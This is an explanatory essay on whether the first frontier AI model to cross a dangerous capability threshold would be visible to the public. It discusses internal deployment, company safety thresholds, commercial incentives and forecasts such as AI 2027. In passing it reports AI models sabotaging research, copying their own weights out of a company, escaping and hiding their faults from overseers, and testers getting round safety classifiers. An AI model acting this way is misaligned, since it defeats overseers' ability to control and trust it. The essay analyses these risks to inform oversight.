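# Would the public see the first AI system to cross a dangerous capability threshold?

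## What a capability threshold is and who gets to use a model first

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest reached at the time. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their staff normally use a new model before any customer can. Most of these companies have defined capability levels at which they would consider a model dangerous, such as the ability to help a small team make a biological weapon or to take over the research that produces better AI. The first model to reach one of these levels may therefore be in use inside a company for weeks or months before the public hears of it. People disagree about how likely this is and how much it would matter.

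### From training run to public release

A developer first pre-trains a model by training a large network to predict text, using an enormous amount of it. Outsiders usually hear nothing at this stage. A rare exception came at the end of November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The developer then fine-tunes the network on examples of good work and rewards it for solving problems, which turns a text predictor into something that can write software or run an experiment. Outsiders usually don't hear about this stage either.

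Capability tests come next. Running them much sooner may be of little use, because benchmark results on an early-stage model might not be informative before fine-tuning, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A developer can compare the new model's scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe. It can also test for a specific skill that experts think attackers need but lack, such as laboratory technique among novices. The most demanding test has novices act out part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, to measure how much more often those with help succeed. Outsiders usually see the results only at release, in the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. One exception is *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical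 capabilities* (August 2026), in which OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold.

The organisation that built the model then starts to use it for real work, not only for testing. This is internal deployment, the second of three stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During research, the company keeps the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments without live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and during external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Anthropic stress-tested its Claude Mythos Preview model for 24 hours before opening it widely to staff. Relative to how much happens during internal deployment, outsiders learn less about it than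 about the other stages. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report as saying that "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments."

Government testers often get access to a model before the public does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testing bodies non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and how the testers found ways around them. The public learns what the testers found only if the company or the agency publishes it.

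In a limited release, the developer gives access only to selected outside partners. The public often first learns at this stage that the model exists and roughly what it can do, because a secret is hard to keep once other organisations are using the model, and because the developer may prefer to announce it. In a public release, any customer can get access, whether free or paid. The system card has normally been published by then, and members of the public can start to discover things about the model that the card omitted.

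Real models do not follow this order strictly. Anthropic's account, cited by Charnock and colleagues, says its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development, so internal deployment overlapped with development. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Companies repeat their tests, and a government body may see a model before or after staff have come to rely on it. The process can also stop before public release. In November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back, and Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of systems in-house, possibly for as long as those systems are in use.

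### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues define it narrowly, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" and count any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, whether or not customers can also use it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data, evaluating other models, doing safety research and maintaining core systems.

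Suppose a company releases a model in May and keeps using it to build the next one. The model's internal deployment ends in May under the narrow definition but continues under the wide one. Under the wide definition, it still matters how much the company lets the model do unsupervised and who reviews its work. Charnock and colleagues use a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that only, or almost only, the developer can use. They acknowledge that these models carry their own dangers, because it will be especially hard for outsiders to assess what the most advanced ones can do, and therefore what a thief could do with one.

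The wide definition seems better for deciding what companies should report. But the period before release is what matters for who sees a dangerous model first, and the two definitions mostly cover the same models in that period.

### What a threshold is, and who writes it

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm and needs stronger safeguards. The developer usually defines it in its own safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025. Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, most commonly for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

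OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-defended systems, with nobody directing the individual steps. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. The wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

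Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, sets one threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel types. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that now keeps novel weapons out of reach. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if it lets that team design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise have required recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and if that weapon could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

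The same policy sets a threshold for AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would have seen without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling.

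"Twice the rate" means that one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At twice the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate, because progress may not rise in proportion to research output.

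Because the definition of this threshold includes the words "observes or expects", a company can meet it before any particular model does. This happened in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on November 10, in which the company declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but they make it hard to say which model was the first to cross. The cyber and biological thresholds do not create this difficulty in the same way, since they describe what a single model can do.

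Companies write these definitions themselves, and the definitions differ. According to METR's table, Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks but not automated AI research, so a Meta model that could do the work of Meta's own researchers would not have crossed any threshold in the policy for that ability. Google DeepMind had thresholds for harmful manipulation, which most of the others lacked. Companies also use the same words differently. Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, which seems closer to OpenAI's "High" threshold than to its "Critical" one. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them choose the thresholds.

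The companies also revise their thresholds. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) reworded its AI R&D threshold after readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer either to capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and in May it changed the threshold for novel weapons. A common standard might settle some of this. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's leaders have proposed capability limits that all companies would share, but left open who would enforce them.

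### What "visible" can mean

A model can be visible to the public in four ways, and people who argue about secrecy in AI sometimes mean different ones.

The public may know that the model exists without being able to use it. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the study covered three recent unreleased models under the names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which are not the names Anthropic uses internally.

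Knowing what a model can do requires more, either test results or a clear statement from the developer that it has reached a threshold. The study gave some of this information. Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. But that figure is self-reported, from informal polls and interviews, and is much less informative than a list of what the model can do.

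People who can use a model do not necessarily know everything it can do. Millions of people could have access to a model with a dangerous ability that none of them has thought to look for.

The last sense is being able to check the developer's claims. Anthropic gave the nonprofit METR a private version of its report and extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The public can check less than METR could, because Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement about METR's wider study by Sam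 McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He conceded that the company had redacted a lot and that this made the work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

### Three gaps

The access gap is the time between a model's first internal deployment and its public release. The knowledge gap is the time between that deployment and the public learning what the model can do. The capability gap is the difference in ability, on a given date, between the best internal model and the best public one.

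In a hypothetical case, a developer's staff start using a model called Heron for real work on March 1. On March 15, the company reports in a system card that Heron can break into well-defended computer networks, and gives forty partner organisations access. Ordinary customers get access on September 1. The knowledge gap is 14 days and the access gap is 184 days. For more than five months, the public knows about a dangerous ability but cannot examine it firsthand.

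The knowledge gap can also be longer than the access gap. If the company had released Heron on March 15 without noticing what it could do to a network, and a customer had discovered this in November, the access gap would have been two weeks and the knowledge gap about eight months.

Releasing a model does not necessarily close the capability gap. If the staff moved on to a stronger successor in August, the public gets Heron on September 1 but is still behind the company. There is no agreed scale for measuring the gap. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures that OpenAI has published,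 because they come from its internal code.

All three measures depend on internal deployment, so they leave out what a model can do while it is still being trained or tested.

### Four expectations about the first crossing

Some people expect the first crossing to happen unseen inside a company, which will use the model for its own research before telling anyone. Others think competition will give the public access soon afterwards, because a developer that withholds its best model loses customers to one that does not. Governments may know first, through early testing and their dealings with the companies. Some also think nobody, including the developer, will recognise the crossing when it happens.

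## The case that the first crossing will happen out of public sight

People who expect the first crossing to happen unseen mostly argue from incentives. A strong enough model may be worth more to the company that made it than to customers, and a company that realises this will be slow to sell it. Stix and colleagues gave the most detailed version of this argument in April 2025 for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

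The view is that the public won't be able to use the model and won't know what it can do. The lack of access is much easier to predict than the lack of knowledge, because most of the incentives are to withhold a model and only a few are to hide it.

### Why a company might keep its best model in-house

A new model is useful before it is ready to sell. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) write that the major models spend months inside their companies for safety testing, capability evaluation and refinement, and they approve of this. The delay applies only to customers. If employees can use the model during testing, more thorough testing lengthens the period in which only the company has it. The company could make its staff wait for the results too, but it would lose months of use.

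Using the model internally in those months may be worth more to the company than selling it. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, and Stix and colleagues expect a model that can do researchers' work to be worth far more than its licence fees. They imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. That was an extrapolation, and the evidence for it in 2025 was modest. Google generated more than a quarter of its new code with AI, and its engineers had an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. Anthropic employees' later estimates of their own productivity are much more striking.

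Selling a model also helps competitors. They can use it for their own research. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would give rivals the tools that speed up its own work. Competitors can also imitate the model by collecting its answers to a very large number of questions and training their own model on them. This is usually much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers, and doesn't require stealing anything.

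Stix and colleagues add that the market may be "winner takes all", but this is a weaker reason to withhold a model than it seems. They argue that training is expensive and use is cheap. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train, and answering a query then cost a few cents, so the leading company could serve a huge market and leave little for the runner-up. A company in that position should want to sell as much as it can, as early as it can. Withholding the model makes sense only if the company is pursuing something worth more than the current market. For Stix and colleagues, that is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, which might give the first company to build it an insurmountable advantage.

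Serving customers also takes up chips that could be running experiments. This conflict may grow as AI takes over research, because the company will then have plenty of researchers and too few chips for their experiments. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario intended as a forecast, describes a company with 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at AI research than any human. Each copy thinks about 50 times as fast as a person, but the company's algorithms improve only about 50 times faster than they otherwise would, because there isn't enough computing power for the experiments. Such a company would be reluctant to use chips for customers, but it would also badly want money for more chips, and customers are one source of it.

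Safety and security concerns also give companies reason to hold models back. When OpenAI began to roll out Astra in September 2026, some cybersecurity customers got it first, other paying customers were to follow, and free users got no access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, Jakub Pachocki told reporters that the company must be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when it isn't confident enough about safety. Withholding a model for such reasons may also give a company a research advantage, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive mattered more. *AI 2027* puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when its fictional company decides not to release a dangerous model, because the company really wants to concentrate on its own research.

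### Why it might also say nothing

None of this requires secrecy. OpenAI's warning about Astra's cyber abilities came weeks before any customer could use the model.

The argument that companies will keep quiet comes mainly from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, which is within that range. He predicted that the leaders of a project that had built AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, would try to keep it secret for longer. They would fear a public backlash and competitors racing harder to catch up, and privately they might also fear being shut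 down. He cites as a precedent the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off the money.

Developers also have a security reason to keep a model secret. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues for more openness but concedes that secrecy gives a model some protection, since thieves are less likely to go after something they haven't heard of.

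Large secrets tend to get out because many people know them. Kokotajlo thinks this will matter less for AGI, because the AI will do much of the work and the project will need fewer people than Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, a contract to analyse military drone footage. Both became public while Google was still working on them. He accepts that he could be wrong if training AGI means learning continuously from millions of conversations with customers, which a company couldn't do in secret. He doesn't expect this, but says he would be glad if it happened.

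His prediction seems reasonable about what executives would want, but it is less convincing about what they could do, because even a small project needs chips, electricity, investors and staff who don't resign in protest.

### How a lead could feed on itself

The incentives described so far might produce a gap of some months between what a company has and what the public has. The feedback argument is meant to show that the gap would grow. It has four steps:

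1. A company's best model speeds up the company's own research.
2. The company pulls further ahead of rivals whose models are weaker.
3. With a longer lead, the company can keep its customers while selling them something well below its best, so competition no longer forces it to release its best model.
4. The public falls further behind, and rivals can't use the best model to catch up, which protects the lead and lets the cycle repeat.

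Stix and colleagues describe the research half of this loop, in which each model helps build a better one that then takes over as the automated researcher. Delaney and Acharya connect the loop to release by asking why a company would sell an automated researcher that could help its competitors catch up.

A company has a strong reason not to sell a model that speeds up its own progress if a competitor would benefit equally from using it. Suppose that company A is six months ahead of company B, and that A's new model doubles A's rate of progress. B, working at the ordinary rate, takes six months to build an equally good model. In that time A makes twelve months' worth of ordinary progress, so its lead grows from six months' worth to twelve. If A had sold the model at the start, and B had got the same benefit from it, A's lead would have stayed at six months' worth, which B could cover in three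 months at double speed.

But if A doesn't sell, B still reaches each level six months after A did, so the difference in ability has doubled but the delay hasn't changed. The delay matters for the third step because A has to offer customers something better than B's best model, which is always as good as the one A had six months earlier. A can therefore hold each model back for nearly six months, as it could before its research sped up. On these assumptions, feedback widens the capability gap without lengthening the access gap. A would need a further advantage, such as a larger share of the world's chips or investment, for the delay to grow as well.

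The premise that AI speeds up its maker's research is partly established. There is good evidence that AI writes much of the code and that employees feel much more productive, but neither is the same as faster research progress. Even in the *AI 2027* scenario, a workforce equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times, only quadruples the rate of algorithmic progress, because research needs more than coding.

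Rivals may have equally good tools. A reader replying to the Effective Altruism Forum post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* objected that such scenarios seem to assume a sudden jump in ability, when steady acceleration is more likely, and that there would probably be a lot of competition. Rivals have caught up quickly in the past, which gives this objection some support.

The claim that a longer lead reduces the pressure to release is also unproven. It is a plausible guess about how executives would behave in a situation that hasn't clearly arisen. The remaining premise is that the public falls further behind when a company releases less, which is true almost by definition if the company keeps improving its internal models.

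The first crossing may happen inside a company even if no company has a long lead. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variation on the original scenario, three American companies are closely matched. One finds a more efficient way for its model to reason, and a second quickly follows and deploys its improved model internally. Each company believes it will lose if it slows down, so all three put research first. If the scenario is right, close competition could keep several dangerous models out of public hands at once, though keeping them all secret would be harder because any of the three companies could leak.

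### Who knows what in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals begin three to nine months behind it. From Agent-0 to Agent-4, its models become steadily less visible to the public as they get better at AI research.

In the story, the first model with a dangerous ability is soon released to the public. In late 2025, OpenBrain has an internal model, Agent-1, that could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. The company assures the government that it has trained the model to refuse such requests. A few months later, competitors' public models match an older OpenBrain model, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. The long period of secrecy begins in January 2027 with Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research.

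| Date in 2027 | What OpenBrain has | Who outside the company knows | What the public has |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2, which might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped | A few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies | Agent-1 and a cheaper version of it |
| February | Agent-2 | US security officials and government testers, after a briefing. China steals the model | No change |
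| March to May | Agent-3, a better coder than any human | The President and his advisers, who have seen an early version | No change |
| July | Agent-3 | Outside evaluators test a weaker version a week before release | Agent-3-mini, and an announcement that OpenBrain has achieved AGI |
| August | Agent-3, with Agent-4 planned | Close allies get limited access to Agent-3. China knows of the plans for Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini |
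| September | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | The story names nobody new | Agent-3-mini |
| October | Agent-4 | Everyone, after a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times* | Agent-3-mini, and the first news of Agent-4 |

In this timeline, the superhuman coder arrives in March, about four months before the public announcement in July. China knows more than the American public for nearly the whole year. Britain has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as external deployment only, so British officials learn nothing about a model that stays inside the company. The difference between the two definitions of internal deployment can therefore matter a lot when a contract relies on one of them.

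In July, OpenBrain's American rivals release models close to what it had in January, and competition again forces it to respond. It releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper. The evaluators retrain this version on public data and find that even it could give amateurs detailed instructions for a biological weapon. The public therefore gets a fair idea of what is possible, but several months late. It hears about Agent-4 within about a month because of a leak.

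*AI 2027* is an illustrative scenario, not evidence that events will go this way. It says that its authors' uncertainty increases substantially after 2026. They chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and in July 2025 they moved their forecast for the superhuman coder back by another year and a half. The order of events matters more here than the dates. The scenario is a useful check on the argument because its authors expect secrecy, yet they wrote a story in which rivals force two releases and an employee reveals the most dangerous model.

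### Harms that need no release

Companies have traditionally tested products before selling them, as car makers do with crash tests, because the buyer was most at risk. METR argued that this is the wrong approach for a powerful AI model, which can endanger the public while only its maker has it. METR still wanted companies to test models before release, but argued that testing at that stage comes too late to prevent some of the worst harms.

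Theft is the clearest case. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. A company can reverse a release by withdrawing access, but training is harder to reverse because the file remains worth stealing even if nobody is using it. Delaney and Acharya add that an ambitious thief would prefer an internal model, since the public release would be months old. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly level three on a five-level AI security scale from the think tank RAND. That should be enough to stop criminal gangs but not a determined state.

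Employees could also misuse a model, perhaps more easily than customers could. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for safety tests and research. Stix and colleagues point out that a person using one of these could have access to abilities that the public version refuses to provide. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, some internal versions may never go through a full set of dangerous-capability tests because the company made them for a small research project and never meant to release them.

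Finally, a model may do things that nobody intended while employees are using it, or even during training. METR's examples are sabotaging research and copying its own weights to computers outside the company. The damage this could do depends a lot on what the company lets the model access. A model that can edit the code used to train its successor can do more damage than one that only answers questions in a chat window, which is how customers would normally use it.

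METR recommended that companies, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and that they try to forecast a model's abilities before training it. Anthropic's 24-hour stress test of Claude Mythos Preview was a step in this direction, though it was brief. METR also wanted companies to disclose dangerous capabilities in models they hadn't released, partly because people can protect themselves against an ability they know about. For example, people can be more suspicious of images if they know that a model can produce photorealistic fakes.

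### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Kokotajlo objects to secrecy mostly because so few people would be checking the systems. In his AI Futures Project essay, a few dozen people inside the company would be responsible for judging whether the newest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. He expects the company to bring in the President early, because a President who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

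He thinks this small group will most likely end up with superhuman systems that it wrongly believes have the goals it intended. Some faults would lead a system to hide them, and he thinks one such fault could be catastrophic once people had trusted the system with enough. If the systems did turn out to be trustworthy, the same few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would set off a race, and that whoever cut the most corners on safety would win it. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China would find out anyway. He notes that the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

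Kokotajlo's argument seems right about China but less clearly right about American competitors, who probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. An announcement might tell them which line of research had worked. If so, secrecy would slow them down, and a company that wanted to stay ahead of its domestic rivals would still have a reason to keep quiet.

He doesn't want companies to publish the weights. He proposes a compromise in which the public knows what the best internal systems can do and at least ten thousand outside researchers have monitored access to them, but terrorists still can't get the weights. He thinks this would put between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower into checking whether the systems are safe. He says he isn't confident in the argument and is less confident in the specific proposals.

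### Can a company afford to stop selling?

The main objection to this case is financial. Delaney and Acharya put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion in 2025. A company that pays for its next model out of sales of the current one can't stop selling without falling behind a competitor that keeps its customers. The objection is stronger if computing power limits research, because chips cost money however many automated researchers a company has.

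One reply is that the company can sell a smaller, cheaper version of its best model, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini. It could also sell what the best model produces, such as software or a promising drug molecule, without giving customers access to the model itself. A competitor would learn much less from those products than from asking the model thousands of questions.

This reply works well against the claim that a company must release its best model, but it does less to show that the public wouldn't know about that model. Buyers can draw conclusions from a weaker version, and if a company began selling excellent software at a tenth of the usual price, people would want to know how. Selling services also uses computing power, so the company would still have to choose between serving customers and running experiments.

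Investors, rather than customers, might provide the money. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain $35 billion of revenue and $40 billion of computing costs in 2026, so the company depends on outside money even while selling as much as it can. Investors may want to see what they are paying for, but a company can show them in private.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the closest there is to a real test of this case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Stix and colleagues took this to mean that any system SSI built before superintelligence, perhaps including one that people would call AGI, would very likely stay inside the company. In July 2026, Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* reported that SSI was valued at about $32 billion, though it still had no product and had given no public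 demonstration in two years. The chip maker Nvidia had just agreed to invest, after SSI gave it what the announcement called "rare access" to its secret research. The deal was expected to increase SSI's training capacity tenfold.

The pledge may not last. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, expected the company to launch its first language model by early the following week. Some other investors were thought to be pressing for a product. Sutskever had not commented, and the article's account of what the model could do relied on speculation and an anonymous trial. No confirmed launch seems to have followed, so SSI may still have nothing on sale.

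According to Globes, SSI has raised $7 billion, enough to cover several training runs at 2025 prices. This shows that a company can do serious research for two years without selling anything, but not that investors would keep funding frontier models year after year without any sales. SSI also hasn't publicly demonstrated that it has built a frontier model.

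## The case that competition keeps the public close behind

Unlike Safe Superintelligence, the companies with the strongest public models have customers to lose. They also have rivals that are about as good and imitators only months behind. Some people therefore expect the public to get a dangerous model, or one nearly as capable, soon after its developer does, whether or not any company wants to be open.

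### How far ahead insiders are

Buck Shlegeris and Anders (2026), in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, estimate the insiders' advantage. The estimate is by Shlegeris, who drafted the post and runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. He compares learning now everything he would know *n* months from now with taking a job at a frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and getting the private information that normally comes with it. His median guess is that he would be indifferent between the two at *n* = 2.5 months, if he cared only about learning things that help AI go well.

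The 2.5-month estimate is one person's judgement. He says the company staff he asked had a similar median view, but he asked informally and would like someone to run a proper survey. He also talks to company researchers all the time and hears rumours, some of which sound to him like leaks of important secrets. The estimate is therefore the gap between an employee and an unusually well-informed outsider, and most of the public is presumably further behind. It is also an average over many kinds of information, so an employee could be much further ahead on a single fact, such as whether a new model can help to make a weapon.

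Shlegeris doesn't give a separate number of months for each kind of information, but he ranks safety practice first. Employees know much more than he does about how companies train models to behave well, what tends to go wrong and how to prevent misuse. For example, very little is public about character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Employees can also see how their colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving. Even here, their advantage may be modest. Some employees he knows moderately changed their views of the danger after seeing inside information, while others told him it made less difference.

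Knowledge of what models can do comes second, and it matters most for whether the public would see a dangerous model. Shlegeris thinks companies now release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them, so employees don't learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders do. He attributes this mostly to competition. OpenAI held back GPT-4 and its reasoning model o1 for much longer, but he doubts it could still hold back a leading model for seven months. He treats Claude Mythos Preview as only a partial exception, because Anthropic published test results a month after staff began using it. He also points out that insiders can misjudge their own models. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who worked on it.

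Algorithms come last, because he doesn't think the companies have many important technical secrets.

Companies keep some projects from most of their staff, and an employee at one company still has to wait for news of the others. Shlegeris guesses that a technical job would close somewhat more than half of the gap between what he knows and what the company's chief executive knows. Secrecy within companies limits the estimate, since the first dangerous model might be one that a company shows to only a few people.

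In an online discussion in early 2025, someone referred to a trend towards companies using new models only internally for long periods, and a commenter replied that he would have thought the trend was flat or towards shorter periods. He could find only weak evidence. Dario Amodei had recently said that Anthropic had trained "Sonnet" 9 to 12 months earlier, but he didn't make clear which of two versions he meant. One had come out seven months before and the other three, so the delay could have been 2 to 5 months or 6 to 9 months. For GPT-4, the commenter counted about seven months from the end of pre-training, which overstates the access gap because it includes fine-tuning. Two models and such a wide range are not enough to establish a trend, so the commenter seems right that the claim of lengthening periods lacked support, though he accepted that things might change later.

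### Why the companies need customers

The commercial argument starts with the cost of chips. A developer has to book much of its computing capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use, and needs growing sales to pay for that capacity. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives a lower figure of up to $807 billion over the coming decade and adds that some of the agreements are conditional. OpenAI's figure is around $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a piece hostile to the company that relays a *Wall Street Journal* report.

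The two companies' sales are large, but much smaller than these commitments.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | About 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | About 11% |
| Where the figures come from | Investor documents seen by *The Wall Street Journal* | A filing with the US securities regulator, except the margin, which Bloomberg reported |

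The figures in the OpenAI column come from Business Today's *OpenAI's revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. A margin of −109% means that OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. The two companies' "adjusted" margins aren't strictly comparable, because each company decides which costs to leave out. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, with those costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit in the second quarter.

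None of the OpenAI figures comes from published, audited accounts. Anthropic's are more reliable because the company could be liable for misstatements. But quarterly results in a share prospectus are normally unaudited, and Anthropic warns on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator has passed judgement on the document's accuracy. Annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year, is less reliable still. In late September, reports put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Less than two weeks later, Mills (2026) gave the corrected figure of $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

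A company in this position needs investors to believe that its sales will keep growing quickly. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculated that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, although that total also relies on press reports.

Customers can also leave quickly. Freedom Bunker describes a *Wall Street Journal* chart of OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models combined. That share rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6, then fell back to the mid-30s. GPT-6.2 had disappointed users in the meantime, and OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below what the company had planned for the quarter. The chart's data came from OpenRouter, a service that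 lets customers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Its users can switch more easily than most, so the chart probably exaggerates how fast the whole market moves.

Anthropic seems to have had the same experience a few months earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the company's slower third quarter largely to customers' dislike of several of its models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected sales to recover because Anthropic had since released Claude Opus 5.5, which he considered the best model available. If he is right, a developer's sales suffer within months when its models are worse than a rival's.

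These figures support the claim that neither company could stop selling, but they are weaker evidence that a company must sell its best model at once. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It also had about $450 billion of cloud computing contracts running for seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Spread evenly, the payments would come to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, and the cash would cover two to three years of them with no sales. Anthropic could afford to hold one model back for six months. OpenAI is less able to afford a delay, but it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons in the same autumn that its revenue stalled.

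The need for revenue does not always favour release, either. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this has a commercial reason to sell good models now, but also one to keep its best automated researcher for itself.

### How quickly others catch up

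A developer that holds a model back can't stop others from building a similar one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how long that takes. They also matter because a developer can't withdraw a model once people have copies, and users can remove its safeguards.

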